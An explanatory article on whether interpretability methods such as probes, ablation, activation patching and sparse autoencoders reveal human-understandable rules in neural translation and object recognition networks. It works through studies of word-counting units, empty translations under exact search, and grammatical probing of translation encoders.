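# Do interpretability tools find human-understandable rules in translation and object recognition networks?

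## Translation networks, vision networks and what a rule inside one would be

Neural networks translate text between languages and name the objects in photographs. Each network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Engineers choose the layout of the chain and start the weights at random, but they don't write instructions for translating or for spotting a car. Instead, an automatic training procedure runs through millions of worked examples (English sentences with their French translations, photographs with their labels) and after each batch shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have given better answers.

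Anyone who has the file of finished weights can read every step of the network's arithmetic, but this doesn't settle what the procedure is, because nothing in the file shows what any number stands for. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of attempts to find out, repeats a comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. A compiled program still runs, but the programmer's variable names and comments are gone, so somebody has to work out that one memory slot holds a date and another a price. A network has the further problem that no version with names ever existed, so there may be nothing to recover except the arithmetic.

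### From a sentence to numbers and back

To translate "The man sees the car" into French, an encoder-decoder translator uses one part, the encoder, to read the English and another, the decoder, to write "L'homme voit la voiture". *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes the best-known early example, which was built at Google.

Each English word first becomes a list of 1,000 numbers learned during training. The encoder then processes the sentence one word at a time, computing a new state at each word from the old state and the word's list. A network with this kind of loop is called a recurrent network. Each number in the state is a unit, and its value for a particular input is the unit's activation. This network had four layers of units, with each layer taking the output of the one below as its input.

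The units here were LSTM cells (long short-term memory). An ordinary recurrent unit computes its value afresh at every word, so information from the start of a long sentence tends to wash out. An LSTM cell holds a stored value c and updates it by

c(new) = f × c(old) + i × g

where g is the fresh material from the current word, and f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network also computes. With f at 1 and i at 0 the cell keeps what it had, for as many words as necessary. With f at 0 and i at 1 it overwrites. With both at 1 it adds.

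After the last word, the encoder represents the sentence, whatever its length, as 8,000 numbers, which are the stored value and output of each cell in four layers of 1,000 cells. The decoder starts from that state, computes a probability for each of the 80,000 French words in its vocabulary, and writes a likely one. It then takes that word as its next input and repeats the process until the most likely next item is an end-of-sentence marker. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes how, in training, the decoder receives the correct translation word by word and the error at its outputs flows back through both the decoder and the encoder. The encoder learns what to store in the 8,000 numbers from this error, without anyone specifying it.

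Researchers long relied on BLEU to score translators. It runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the word sequences in the output match those in a human translation (the reference). It takes the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, then the shares of word pairs, triples and runs of four, and calculates the geometric mean of those shares. It lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. If the reference is "L'homme voit la voiture" and the machine writes "L'homme regarde la voiture" ("looks at" for "sees"), four of the five words match, counting "l'" as a word, as do two of the four pairs and none of the triples. The geometric mean is therefore zero, even though the translation is nearly right. To avoid this, researchers pool the counts over thousands of sentences, but "regarde" still lowers the score exactly as much as "mange" ("eats")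 would.

On English-to-French translation, five of these LSTM networks averaged together scored 34.8, against 33.3 for an older system that worked from tables of phrases. More relevant here, a single network's score rose from 25.9 to 30.6 when Sutskever and colleagues fed in the English sentences backwards. They suggested, plausibly, that this put the first English words right next to the first French words, which made the link easier to learn. But they wrote that they had no complete explanation, even though they had built the network and could read all 384 million of its weights.

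Squeezing every sentence into a list of fixed length was an obvious weak point. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed it by keeping one list of numbers per English word and letting the decoder draw on all of them. Before writing French word number i, the network computes a score e(i,j) for each English position j, from the decoder's current state and the list at j. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

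α(i,j) = exp e(i,j) / Σₖ exp e(i,k)

and hands the decoder the average of the lists under those weights. This is attention. In networks that had trained on sentences of up to 50 words, it raised BLEU from 17.8 to 26.8, and the scores no longer collapsed on long sentences.

Attention weights can also be displayed as a grid, with English words along one side and French along the other. In the grids that Bahdanau and colleagues printed, the bright squares mostly fall where a bilingual reader would put them. French has four words for "the", and the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun. For "the man", which opens the running sentence, the network wrote "l'homme", and when it wrote "l'" its weights lay on both "the" and "man". One would expect this if the network checked the noun before choosing the article. One would also expect it from many other computations, since a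 grid shows where information came from but not what the decoder did with it.

The Transformer, which has largely replaced recurrent networks since 2017, drops the word-by-word loop and uses only attention to mix information between words. Each word has its own list of numbers in every layer. Several attention heads work in parallel in each layer, each with its own weights over the other words. At "sees", one head might draw mostly on "man" while another draws on whichever word comes next. A block of ordinary units then processes each position separately before the next layer begins.

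### From pixels to a label

An object recognition network might receive a photograph of a car seen from the side. A typical input image is 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network's input is 150,528 numbers. The network outputs one score for each possible label, often a thousand in total, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities.

In between, the standard design from about 2012 on was convolution. A convolutional layer has small grids of weights, perhaps three pixels by three. It slides each grid across the picture. At every position, it multiplies the pixels by the weights, adds the products, and usually replaces a negative sum with zero. If the weights are negative on the left of the grid and positive on the right, the sum is large wherever the picture changes from dark to light from left to right, such as at the right edge of a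 black tyre against a pale wall. The results form a map of the picture that is bright at such edges. Because the same weights produced every number on that map, researchers treat the whole map as one unit.

The next layer slides its own grids over the maps from the layer below, so its units can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers repeat the process. The maps shrink from layer to layer, and a unit near the top takes input from most of the photograph. A unit somewhere in the middle could plausibly respond to wheels, but the layout doesn't require this, and training rewards only the right final label. A vision Transformer instead cuts the photograph into square patches and treats them much as a translation network treats words, with attention heads that move information between patches.

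Most of the findings about rules in networks date from 2016 to 2020 and concern small networks built for one task. Vision Transformers and large language models now do much of that work, and the language models learn to translate while learning to continue text of every kind. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that most of the 36 systems submitted to that annual competition used language models, and that the best system overall was Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe entering all 23 translation directions the next year, using language models to write candidate translations and further model calls to vote between them in pairs. Dedicated translation networks have also grown. The largest in *Hy-MT3*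 (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) has about 30 billion weights, some eighty times as many as the 2014 network, though it uses only 3 billion of them at a time. Finding a rule in a small recurrent translator therefore doesn't establish whether these large models contain anything like it.

BLEU is now dated, as those networks are. The Tencent team reprints official WMT26 figures for how well automatic scores agree with human judges, averaged over two measures of agreement. A multilingual variant of BLEU reached 0.725, and the best official entry, a language model acting as judge, reached 0.830. The newer scores also have problems. Kocmi and colleagues report that at WMT25 one system came first on the automatic rankings in all but one language pair and did considerably worse with human judges. These flaws matter less than they might seem to for experiments on the inside of a network. If switching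 off a unit lowers BLEU by ten points, the unit was doing something, but a researcher has to read the translations to find out what.

### What would count as a rule

High-level logic means a procedure that yields the network's output and is stated in the terms people use for the task, such as word, tense and subject for translation, or wheel and window for object recognition. Without the requirement about terms, every network would qualify, because its arithmetic is also a procedure that yields its output.

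People who claim to have found human-understandable rules in a network can mean different things. The weakest claim is that the network represents a variable somebody can name. For example, an activation, or a pattern across many activations, is high when the subject of a sentence is plural or when a picture contains a wheel. A stronger claim also describes how the network combines such variables, as in "if the noun starts with a vowel sound, write l'" or "wheels below and windows above make a car". The strongest claim is that a person could write out an algorithm for translating, or for telling a thousand kinds of object apart, that matches what the network does from input to output. The weakest claim can be true when the strongest is false, because a translation network could have a unit that tracks plural subjects and otherwise rely on many special cases.

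The 2014 LSTM paper already reports a modest finding. Sutskever and colleagues ran phrases through the encoder, reduced the resulting states to two dimensions and plotted them. Phrases with the same meaning landed near each other, even when only word order distinguished them from phrases with a different meaning. Changing a phrase from active to passive moved its state little. So the state carries information about who did what to whom, but the plot doesn't show whether the decoder uses it.

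Because of that gap, a proposed rule needs several tests. Are the rule's variables represented in the activations? Does the network use them, so that changing a variable inside the network changes the output as the rule predicts? Is the rule sufficient, meaning that someone who applied it by hand would reproduce what the network does, including its mistakes? Is it general, or does it hold only for the kind of input on which it was found?

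An invented example shows how the first two come apart. Imagine a tiny translator that knows only a few sentences about men and cars, and must choose between a singular and a plural French verb. It has a unit P, which is 1 when the English subject is plural, and a unit S, which is 1 when the English verb is "see" and 0 when it is "sees" or "saw". The part that writes the French verb picks the plural form if S is 1. The weight from P to that part happens to be zero. (Some other part takes care of tense.)

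| English sentence | P | S | French verb written | Correct verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The man sees the car | 0 | 0 | voit | voit |
| The men see the car | 1 | 1 | voient | voient |
| The man saw the car | 0 | 0 | voyait | voyait |
| The men saw the car | 1 | 0 | voyait | voyaient |

A researcher who suspects that this network follows the schoolbook rule, "the verb agrees with its subject", will find P, which tracks the number of the subject without error. But setting P to any value leaves the French unchanged, so the network represents the rule's variable without using it. If the researcher tests only present-tense sentences, the schoolbook rule also predicts every output. It fails on the last row because English "saw" is the same for one man and for several. The rule this network does follow, "plural if the English verb is 'see'", predicts the output in all four rows, including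 the mistake.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about the inside of networks on a finer scale of six levels. The lowest is "some decoder can extract the variable better than guesswork", and the highest is an account that predicts the results of interventions not used to build it. Causal use and successful substitution are separate levels, and they warn that meeting one level does not necessarily imply meeting those below it. A substitute can preserve a network's behaviour without computing it in the same way, as the schoolbook rule did in the present tense. Causal abstraction, the formal theory of matching a network to an algorithm, makes such requirements exact.

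### The tools

Some tools only observe the network. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the number of the subject, from a network's activations. If it does well on sentences it hasn't seen, the activations contain information about that property. A probe on P in the toy translator would be right every time, which illustrates the standard warning that a probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use the property. Feature visualisation, used mostly for vision networks, searches for the image that most strongly activates a unit, either by picking from a collection of photographs or by adjusting the pixels of an artificial image step by step. A person then decides what the image shows, such as a wheel, so the method relies partly on human judgement.

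Other tools interfere with the network while it runs. Ablation switches off a unit or an attention head to see what the network can no longer do. Researchers set the activation to zero or replace it with its average over many inputs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that zero can mislead because the activation may never be zero in normal use, so the damage may come from giving later layers unusual input. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the change in output. For the toy translator, a researcher would run "The men see the car", save the activations, and then run "The man sees the car" with one saved value pasted in. Pasting in P leaves "voit" unchanged, while pasting in S turns it into "voient". Steering adds to activations, or sets them, to push the output in a chosen direction. For example, holding S at 1 makes every verb plural.

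With enough such experiments, a researcher may be able to map a circuit, which is a set of units or heads, and the connections between them, that together perform an identifiable task. P and S are convenient examples because each stands for one thing, but real units often don't.

### Units with several meanings

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reproduces an example of a unit in a vision network that responds to two types of animal face and also to the bodies of cars. In language models, a single unit may respond to city names, date formats and fragments of computer code, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Such units are called polysemantic. They make it harder to read rules off a network one unit at a time, because a unit that responds to cars might be active when the picture shows a dog.

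One cause is just the choice of axes. Suppose two units store two properties, "wheel" and "fur", one each. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees makes "wheel" raise both units and "fur" raise one and lower the other, so both units respond to both properties. Shi and colleagues point out that this loses nothing, because rotating back gives the original values. The network still keeps wheel and fur completely separate, but along directions that don't line up with single units.

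The other cause is crowding. A network may have more properties to track than it has units, and it can fit them in by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The smallest example in Shi and colleagues' survey stores two properties in one number by adding 1 if the first is present and subtracting 1 if the second is. A positive value then means the first and a negative value the second. This halves the number of units needed and fails only when both properties are present, because they cancel and the result is 0, the same as when neither is present. If each property appears independently in one input out of a hundred, both appear together in one out of ten thousand. The same example shows that the usual probe, which is linear, can score poorly even when the information is present. It computes a weighted sum, and however rare the two properties are, it never accounts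 for more than half of the variation in either. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly.

Letting features share overlapping directions is worthwhile only when the features are rare, and there is some sign of this in real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which trained very small networks and observed overlapping directions forming, points to InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, where polysemantic units become more common in the later layers. Those layers detect more specific things, such as a particular breed of dog, which appear less often than edges. The paper offers this as one natural explanation, but expresses much less confidence that the exact geometry of its toy networks carries over. Lack of capacity can't be the full explanation, because Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that units sometimes end up with several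 meanings even in networks with capacity left over.

If the meaningful things are directions, researchers need a way to find them, and the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active, as they used to do with single units. Features are rather easy to name, though, so one with a convincing name still has to pass the same tests as P. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of the usual evaluations.

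## A word counter in a translation network

The design of an encoder-decoder translator doesn't fix how many words the decoder should write before its end-of-sentence marker. Older statistical translators multiplied together separately estimated probabilities for words and phrases. Each extra word multiplied the total by another number below 1, so these systems tended to stop too soon. Their builders compensated by adding a bonus for each word, which they tuned to maximize BLEU. The systems also kept track of which source words they had translated, so it was clear when a sentence was finished. LSTM translators have neither mechanism, yet their output is on average almost exactly as long as the human references. Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) tried to find out how in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*.

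### Four units and two letters

They started with a network small enough to inspect completely. It had four LSTM units, and its task was to "translate" a string of a's and b's into itself. They trained it on 2,500 random strings of up to nine letters.

Each string had only four stored values, so the researchers could plot them all and work out what each one recorded. Unit 1 held the length as a negative number, for example −6.99 for a string of seven letters. Unit 2 held the number of b's minus the number of a's, plus 1 if the string ended in a. Unit 3 held the number of a's at the start, or a value below 1 if the string started with b. Unit 4 had a messier pattern. It was positive for strings made only of b's, with or without a final a, and otherwise mixed length with the excess of b's over a's.

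Unit 1 keeps track of length. When the encoder reads "ababbb", each letter lowers the unit's value by about 1, so it ends near −6. The decoder starts from there, and each letter it writes raises the value by about 1. After six letters the value is back near zero, and the probability of the end marker, tiny until then, rises sharply. An LSTM cell does this if both its gates stay near 1 while the fresh material g is near −1 during reading and near +1 during writing. A person could describe the rule as counting the letters in the input, then writing the same number before stopping.

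The network also handled lengths that weren't in its training data. On strings of up to 14 letters, it sometimes confused an a with a b, but it always got the length right. Given 28 b's, it wrote 27. Shi and colleagues attribute this error to the steps, which aren't exactly 1. If, for example, the steps up were 2 per cent larger than the steps down, the difference would add up to about a quarter of a letter over 14 letters, which is too little to matter, but to more than half a letter over 28. A network that had memorised a list of lengths would have had no entry for 14, and we wouldn't expect it to miss 28 by just one.

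The rule does well on sufficiency and generality, since it accounts for new inputs and even for a mistake. The evidence that the network uses unit 1 is less direct, because nobody set the unit to −3 in the middle of a long string to see whether the copy stopped three letters later. It probably would, since there are only three other units, but unit 4 also carries some information about length.

### A thousand units and real sentences

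The full-scale network translated English into French. It had two layers of 1,000 LSTM units and was trained on 12 million sentence pairs. This time Shi and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the encoder's stored values at 143,379 word positions to predict how many words the encoder had read. R², the share of the variation in word count that the prediction accounts for, was 0.990 for the first layer and 0.981 for the second.

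No single unit came close to that. The best in the second layer, unit 109, reached 0.894. The gap is larger than it looks, because the typical error of such a prediction is √(1 − R²) times the spread of the lengths. If the lengths had a standard deviation of 10 words, the first layer as a whole would be off by about one word and unit 109 by more than three. Adding unit 334 to unit 109 raised R² to 0.936, and the best set of seven units reached 0.955. (Later studies of other translators also found single units that track position.)

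The stopping rule also has to be more complicated here. The French half of the training data has about 15 per cent more words than the English half, and the right length for a translation depends on the wording the decoder chooses. A counter that dropped by one for each French word and stopped at zero would cut many translations short. For a sample sentence, Shi and colleagues plotted units 109 and 334 alongside the probability of the end marker, which jumped from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ to 0.998 at the end. They concluded that the two units "do not form a simple switch that controls length" but have a graded influence on the decision to stop.

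That is a reasonable reading of the plot, but the paper contains no ablation, so the evidence is only correlational. The encoder clearly represents length, but anything that changes steadily through a sentence correlates with length. How much the decoder relies on unit 109 is unknown.

### Half of the best translations are empty

Four years later, two of the same researchers published a result that is hard to reconcile with the counter. A decoder can't score every possible French or German sentence, so it normally uses beam search, which keeps only the k most probable partial translations at each step, where k is typically 10. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) raised k to 512 in Transformer translators. For about half of their 200 German test sentences, the most probable English translation was then empty, containing only the end marker.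 The proportion was similar from English to German, but only 1 to 3 per cent of translations between Chinese and Japanese were empty.

The error came from the network's own probabilities, not from the wide search. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, had already built a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that has fallen below the best complete one. Their English-German Transformer gave its highest probability to the empty translation for 51.8 per cent of 2,169 sentences. With a k of 10, the same network produced no empty translations, and its output was on average exactly as long as the references. In everyday use, then, translations are the right length partly because the search is too narrow to find the one that the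 network scores highest.

Shi and colleagues use a 20-word example to show how an empty translation can score higher than a full one. Researchers usually add the logarithms of word probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. In the German-English network, the words of the reference translation had an average log probability of −0.40, so 20 words total −8.0. The empty translation's score is just the log probability of the end marker in first place, which was −8.94. In this example the full translation still wins, with a probability of roughly 1 in 3,000 against 1 in 7,600.

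Those figures come from a network trained without label smoothing, a popular technique for reducing overconfidence. Normally, training pushes the probability the network assigns to the correct next word towards 1. With label smoothing, the target is 0.9, and the other 0.1 is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

| German to English, 20 words | Full translation | Empty translation | Winner |
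| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without label smoothing | −8.0 | −8.94 | full |
| With label smoothing | −10.2 | −9.41 | empty |

Smoothing made the empty translation slightly less probable. But it also slightly lowered the probability of each word in the full translation, and over a 20-word sentence those 20 reductions compound.

Label smoothing can't be the main cause, since 43 per cent of the German-English outputs were empty without it. Given the averages above, the empty translation scores higher than any translation longer than 22 words, even in the unsmoothed network. Shi and colleagues found a second cause in the end marker. The decoder scores each candidate word by comparing its current state with a fixed list of numbers for that word, and the end marker has the same list for sentences of every length. Training has to make this list fit the decoder's state whether a sentence ends after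 five words or thirty, and as a result it also partly fits the state at the first position, where no training sentence ended.

To test this, they gave each sentence length its own end marker, 512 in all. The marker for seven-word sentences, for example, could end a translation only after seven words. Empty outputs from German to English fell from 52.5 to 2.5 per cent, even though label smoothing stayed on for ordinary words. The log probability of stopping immediately dropped from −9.41 to −30.7, about as low as that of the least likely word in the vocabulary. But outputs were still too short on average. With a k of 512, their average length rose from 26 to 74 per cent of the reference length.

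They also varied how predictable the length was. English sentences of the same length have German translations of very different lengths, which should increase the spillover. When they trained a network only on pairs with the more common German lengths for each English length, empty outputs fell from 42.5 to 1 per cent.

### Whether the counter survives

If units count words and keep the end marker's probability low until the count is complete, an empty translation should be nearly impossible. Shi and colleagues make this point, citing the 2016 work on the counter, but they didn't look for counting units in their own networks, which were Transformers. A Transformer normally receives each word's position as part of its input, so it doesn't have to count words as an LSTM does and may not have counting units.

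The difference in architecture is only a partial defence, because Stahlberg and Byrne also ran their exact search on an LSTM translator and got empty translations for 47.7 per cent of the sentences. Nobody has reported whether that network contained anything like unit 109. If it did, the unit wasn't enough to stop the empty translation from scoring highest for those sentences.

The difference in search is a better defence. A log-probability of −9.41 is about 1 in 12,000, which is low enough for any decoder that picks a likely word at each step to avoid the empty translation. It's too high only when compared with the product of 20 other probabilities. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue more generally that the single most probable translation is a poor guide to what a network has learned. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable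 sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. When Eikema and Aziz drew translations at random from the networks' probabilities, the lengths matched the references reasonably well. They drew 1,000 translations per sentence, and in every language pair no more than a third of the test sentences produced any empty ones. Those that did produced 1.2 on average.

Empty outputs aren't necessarily a sign of bad training either. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a perfectly trained network whose training data contain a share ε of junk, split evenly among ten bad outputs. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a bad output becomes the most probable one only when ε/10 exceeds (1 − ε)/20, which means more than a third of the data is junk. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ good outputs, as there might be for the summary of a scientific paper, less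 than one junk example in a trillion is enough. This can't explain the 2020 experiments, where the researchers had removed every empty sentence from the training data, but it does explain why better training might not fix the problem. In LLaMA-7B, a general language model from 2023, the most probable answer was empty for 70.7 per cent of prompts.

I therefore read the empty translations as a limit on the counter.

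A person following the rule "count in, count out, stop at zero" would never prefer an empty output to a translation. The rule may still describe how the decoder produces its usual translations, but not the probabilities it assigns to other possible outputs.

### Counting in Transformers

Transformers don't seem to learn the copying rule as readily. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained one to copy strings of 11 to 15 symbols, using only two different symbols. It copied every new string of those lengths perfectly, but none of 16 to 20 symbols. The comparison with the LSTM copier isn't quite fair, because they counted a copy with even one wrong symbol as a failure. But their English-Czech translators also depended on the training lengths. Networks trained only on long sentences wrote up to ten times too much when given short ones.

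Large language models carry information about length, spread over many units. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, predicted how many words a model had written so far from the output of its second attention layer, with an R² of up to 0.99. The best single unit out of 5,120 in one Llama 2 model reached only about 0.4. Unlike the 2016 study, theirs included interventions. Multiplying the ten most length-related units by −10 lengthened one summary from 7 words to 19, while doing the same to the least related units changed nothing. Changing units they had selected using summaries also altered the length of translations into German. The method is crude, since the same multiplication reduced another summary to "S.", and the method failed on several newer models unless the researchers fine-tuned them first.

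A stopping rule also needs an estimate of how much is left to write. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict this amount. On school mathematics problems, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was off by about 37 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 70 for always guessing the median. Pushing the activations in one layer along the probe's direction changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to anywhere between 155 and 283. They didn't try a random direction for comparison, and they leave open whether the model uses this estimate when its activations aren't altered.

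The most complete account of a counter in a Transformer is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line, and certain attention heads compare it with the width of earlier lines to estimate the space left. Later layers combine this estimate with the length of the likely next word, and the model predicts a line break if the word won't fit. Removing the part of the activations that carries the count made predictions much worse only where a line break was due. Swapping in the average activations for a different count changed the model's decision to break the line accordingly.

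A linear probe predicted this character count with an R² of 0.985, almost the same as in the 2016 translator. Yet the activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve in about six dimensions, which several attention heads build together, rather than along a straight line as a single rising number. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very large values or gaps too small to tell neighbours apart. The high R² values of 2016 could come from either a line or a curve, so they don't show that the English-French network counted the way the four-unit copier did.

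## Grammar in the encoder of a translation network

Before neural networks, people who built translation systems often described the task as a pyramid. A system starts at the bottom of one side with the words of the source sentence and climbs by working out the grammar and then the meaning. At the top, it would hold the sentence in a form that belongs to no particular language. It then goes down the other side to the words of the target language. Jim Glass, a research scientist at MIT, described this pyramid in MIT News' *Reading a neural network's mind* and added that the higher a system climbed, the easier it should be to translate into a new language. He, his student Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute wanted to know which parts of the pyramid, if any, exist inside a trained network.

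A network can count words without representing their grammatical categories. If the pyramid is right, the encoder should also represent nouns, verbs, tenses and plurals, and should do so in lower layers than it represents meaning. Translation networks aren't given these categories in training, so a network that represents them has learned them because they help with translation.

### How researchers probe for grammar

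Suppose we want to know whether an Arabic-English translator with 500 units per layer represents parts of speech. Researchers first freeze its weights, so that nothing they do afterwards can teach it grammar. They run sentences through the encoder and save the 500 activations at each word, together with the word's correct tag (noun, verb and so on). The tags come from people who annotated the text by hand or from an existing tagging program. The probe then learns to predict the tag from these activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a score for each tag k,

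s(k) = b(k) + Σⱼ a(k,j) × h(j)

where h(j) is the activation of unit j, and chooses the tag with the highest score. Training changes only the probe's own numbers a and b. The result is the percentage of words it tags correctly in sentences it hasn't seen.

That percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline. A probe that always gives the most common tag might score 20 per cent, and a table listing each word's usual tag scores far higher, since most words have only one tag.

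Shi, Padhi and Knight were among the first to apply linear probes to a translator, in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016). They predicted syntactic properties of English sentences from the encoder's activations and found that the activations carry syntactic information, although the encoder had received only strings of words. Chang and Rafferty followed up in *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020) with networks that translated English into six languages. They used probes to predict which phrases contain each word. In "The man sees the car", for example, "car" is part of a noun phrase, which is part of a verb phrase, which is part of the sentence. The encoders learned similar syntax regardless of the target language, relying on explicit cues such as word endings.

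Chang and Rafferty also compared the networks with a parser that uses explicit grammar rules, each with a probability, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". The parser scored lower overall, but it often did well on sentences where the networks did badly. If the encoders applied the same rules as the parser, they should mostly make mistakes on the same sentences. So a probe can find the categories of a textbook grammar in a network that doesn't use the textbook's rules to derive them.

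### Parts of speech, layer by layer

The MIT and Qatar group worked mainly on languages with richer word forms than English. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained two-layer LSTM networks with attention on TED talks. The networks translated Arabic, German, French and Czech into English, and Arabic also into Hebrew and German. The probe had one hidden layer of 500 units, so it could combine activations in more complex ways than a weighted sum. A linear probe scored lower but showed similar trends.

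The table shows the percentage of words that the probe tagged correctly for three of the source languages. The "input list" is the list of numbers that represents a word before the encoder processes the sentence.

| Language, translated into English | Number of tags | Input list | First layer | Second layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 54 | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| French | 33 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
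| Czech | 368 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |

In each of these networks, the first layer does best. Belinkov and colleagues conclude that lower layers concentrate on the structure of words and higher ones on meaning, especially since adding a second layer improved translation. According to MIT News, they later found that higher layers did better at semantic tagging, which distinguishes the "herself" in "she bought the book herself" from the one in "she herself bought the book", while a part-of-speech tagger labels both as pronouns. This order, from word structure to meaning, is roughly what the pyramid predicts.

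The column of input lists makes the support look weaker. A word's input list is the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe that reads it can't do better than giving each word its most likely tag. In German, that probe already scores 91.1 per cent, and the encoder's use of the rest of the sentence adds 2.5 points. The two layers differ by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

Much of the remaining information comes from spelling. The networks in the table treat each word as an indivisible item. When Belinkov and colleagues let the Arabic-English network read the letters as well, accuracy rose from 89.6 to 95.4 per cent. On words that weren't in the training data, the equivalent gain in the Arabic-Hebrew network was 37.6 points. Arabic writes "the" as a prefix, "al-", and marks many plurals with regular endings, so a network that reads letters can recognise a definite plural noun that wasn't in its training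 data. For full morphological descriptions, of which the Arabic data contain 1,969, accuracy in the Arabic-English network rose from 67.7 to 81.7 per cent. A program built for the purpose reached 84.1 per cent. A person could state these regularities as rules ("al- at the start means definite"), but the probe doesn't show whether the network applies such general rules.

The probe did best on the network that translated Arabic into English, worse with German and worst of the three with Hebrew. This was unexpected because Hebrew and German mark more grammar on their words than English does, so a network translating into them might be expected to keep more of the Arabic grammar. One explanation is that the English network was the best translator. But good output alone doesn't guarantee activations that are good for tagging. A network can copy a word without identifying it as a noun, and one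 that copied its Arabic input almost perfectly had worse activations. The same happened in German, where the probe scored 93.5 per cent on a network translating into English and 89.3 on one copying German.

### The decoder result that changed

In the original version of the paper, probes scored 89.6 per cent on the encoder of the Arabic-English network but only 43.9 per cent on the decoder of the English-Arabic one. Always choosing the most common tag would score 20 per cent. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that attention was responsible, because a decoder that can look back at the source at every step has less need to learn about words itself. Consistent with this, the decoder's score rose to 50.4 per cent in a network without attention.

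Building on this finding, the group trained a network to translate and to analyse the word forms of the target language. MIT News reported that the network's accuracy in translating English to German improved by 3 per cent.

In a revised version of the paper, the decoder scores 86.7 per cent, only slightly below the encoder. An appendix now lists the old figures for all five language pairs as the accuracy of predicting the next word's tag, so the original experiment had evidently matched each decoder state with the tag of the word after the one the decoder had just received. The attention explanation no longer holds either, since the decoder's corrected score without attention is 85.5. The encoder does depend on attention, and its score drops to 74.1 without it. The improvement in English-German translation may still be real, but a decoder that learns very little about word structure can't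 explain it.

The probe identified the next word's tag only 36 to 54 per cent of the time, even though only one layer separates the probed decoder state from the choice of that word. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a sentence can usually continue in several ways. Belinkov and colleagues infer that most of the computation that selects a word happens in the last layer.

### Control tasks and selectivity

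One objection to all these percentages is that the probe itself may have learned the grammar. It trains on many thousands of tagged words, so if the activations identify each word, the probe can memorise a tag for each one even if the network doesn't represent parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from the activations, as long as they lose no information about the input.

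To fix this, they give the probe a second task, the control task, that has nothing to do with grammar. They assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. "Car" might be tagged as a preposition and "the" as an adverb. No network would represent these categories, so a probe can only get them right by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

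An invented example shows what the subtraction does. A text has 100 words and two possible tags, noun and verb. Eighty of the words, such as "car" and "bring", only have one tag. The other 20 are words like "saw", which are nouns half the time. Probe A recognises each word and looks up its usual tag. It gets the 80 right, plus half of the 20, for a score of 90. Probe B can't tell individual words apart, but it uses a direction in the activations that separates nouns from verbs in context, and it also gets 90 right. Both probes are then retrained on random tags, chosen by tossing a coin once for each word in the vocabulary.

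| | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe A, which memorises words | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| Probe B, which reads a noun-verb signal | 90 | 50 | 40 |

Probe A does even better than before, because "saw" now has the same tag everywhere. Probe B's signal no longer helps, so its accuracy falls to chance. The two probes were equally accurate on the real tags, but only Probe B's accuracy is evidence about the network.

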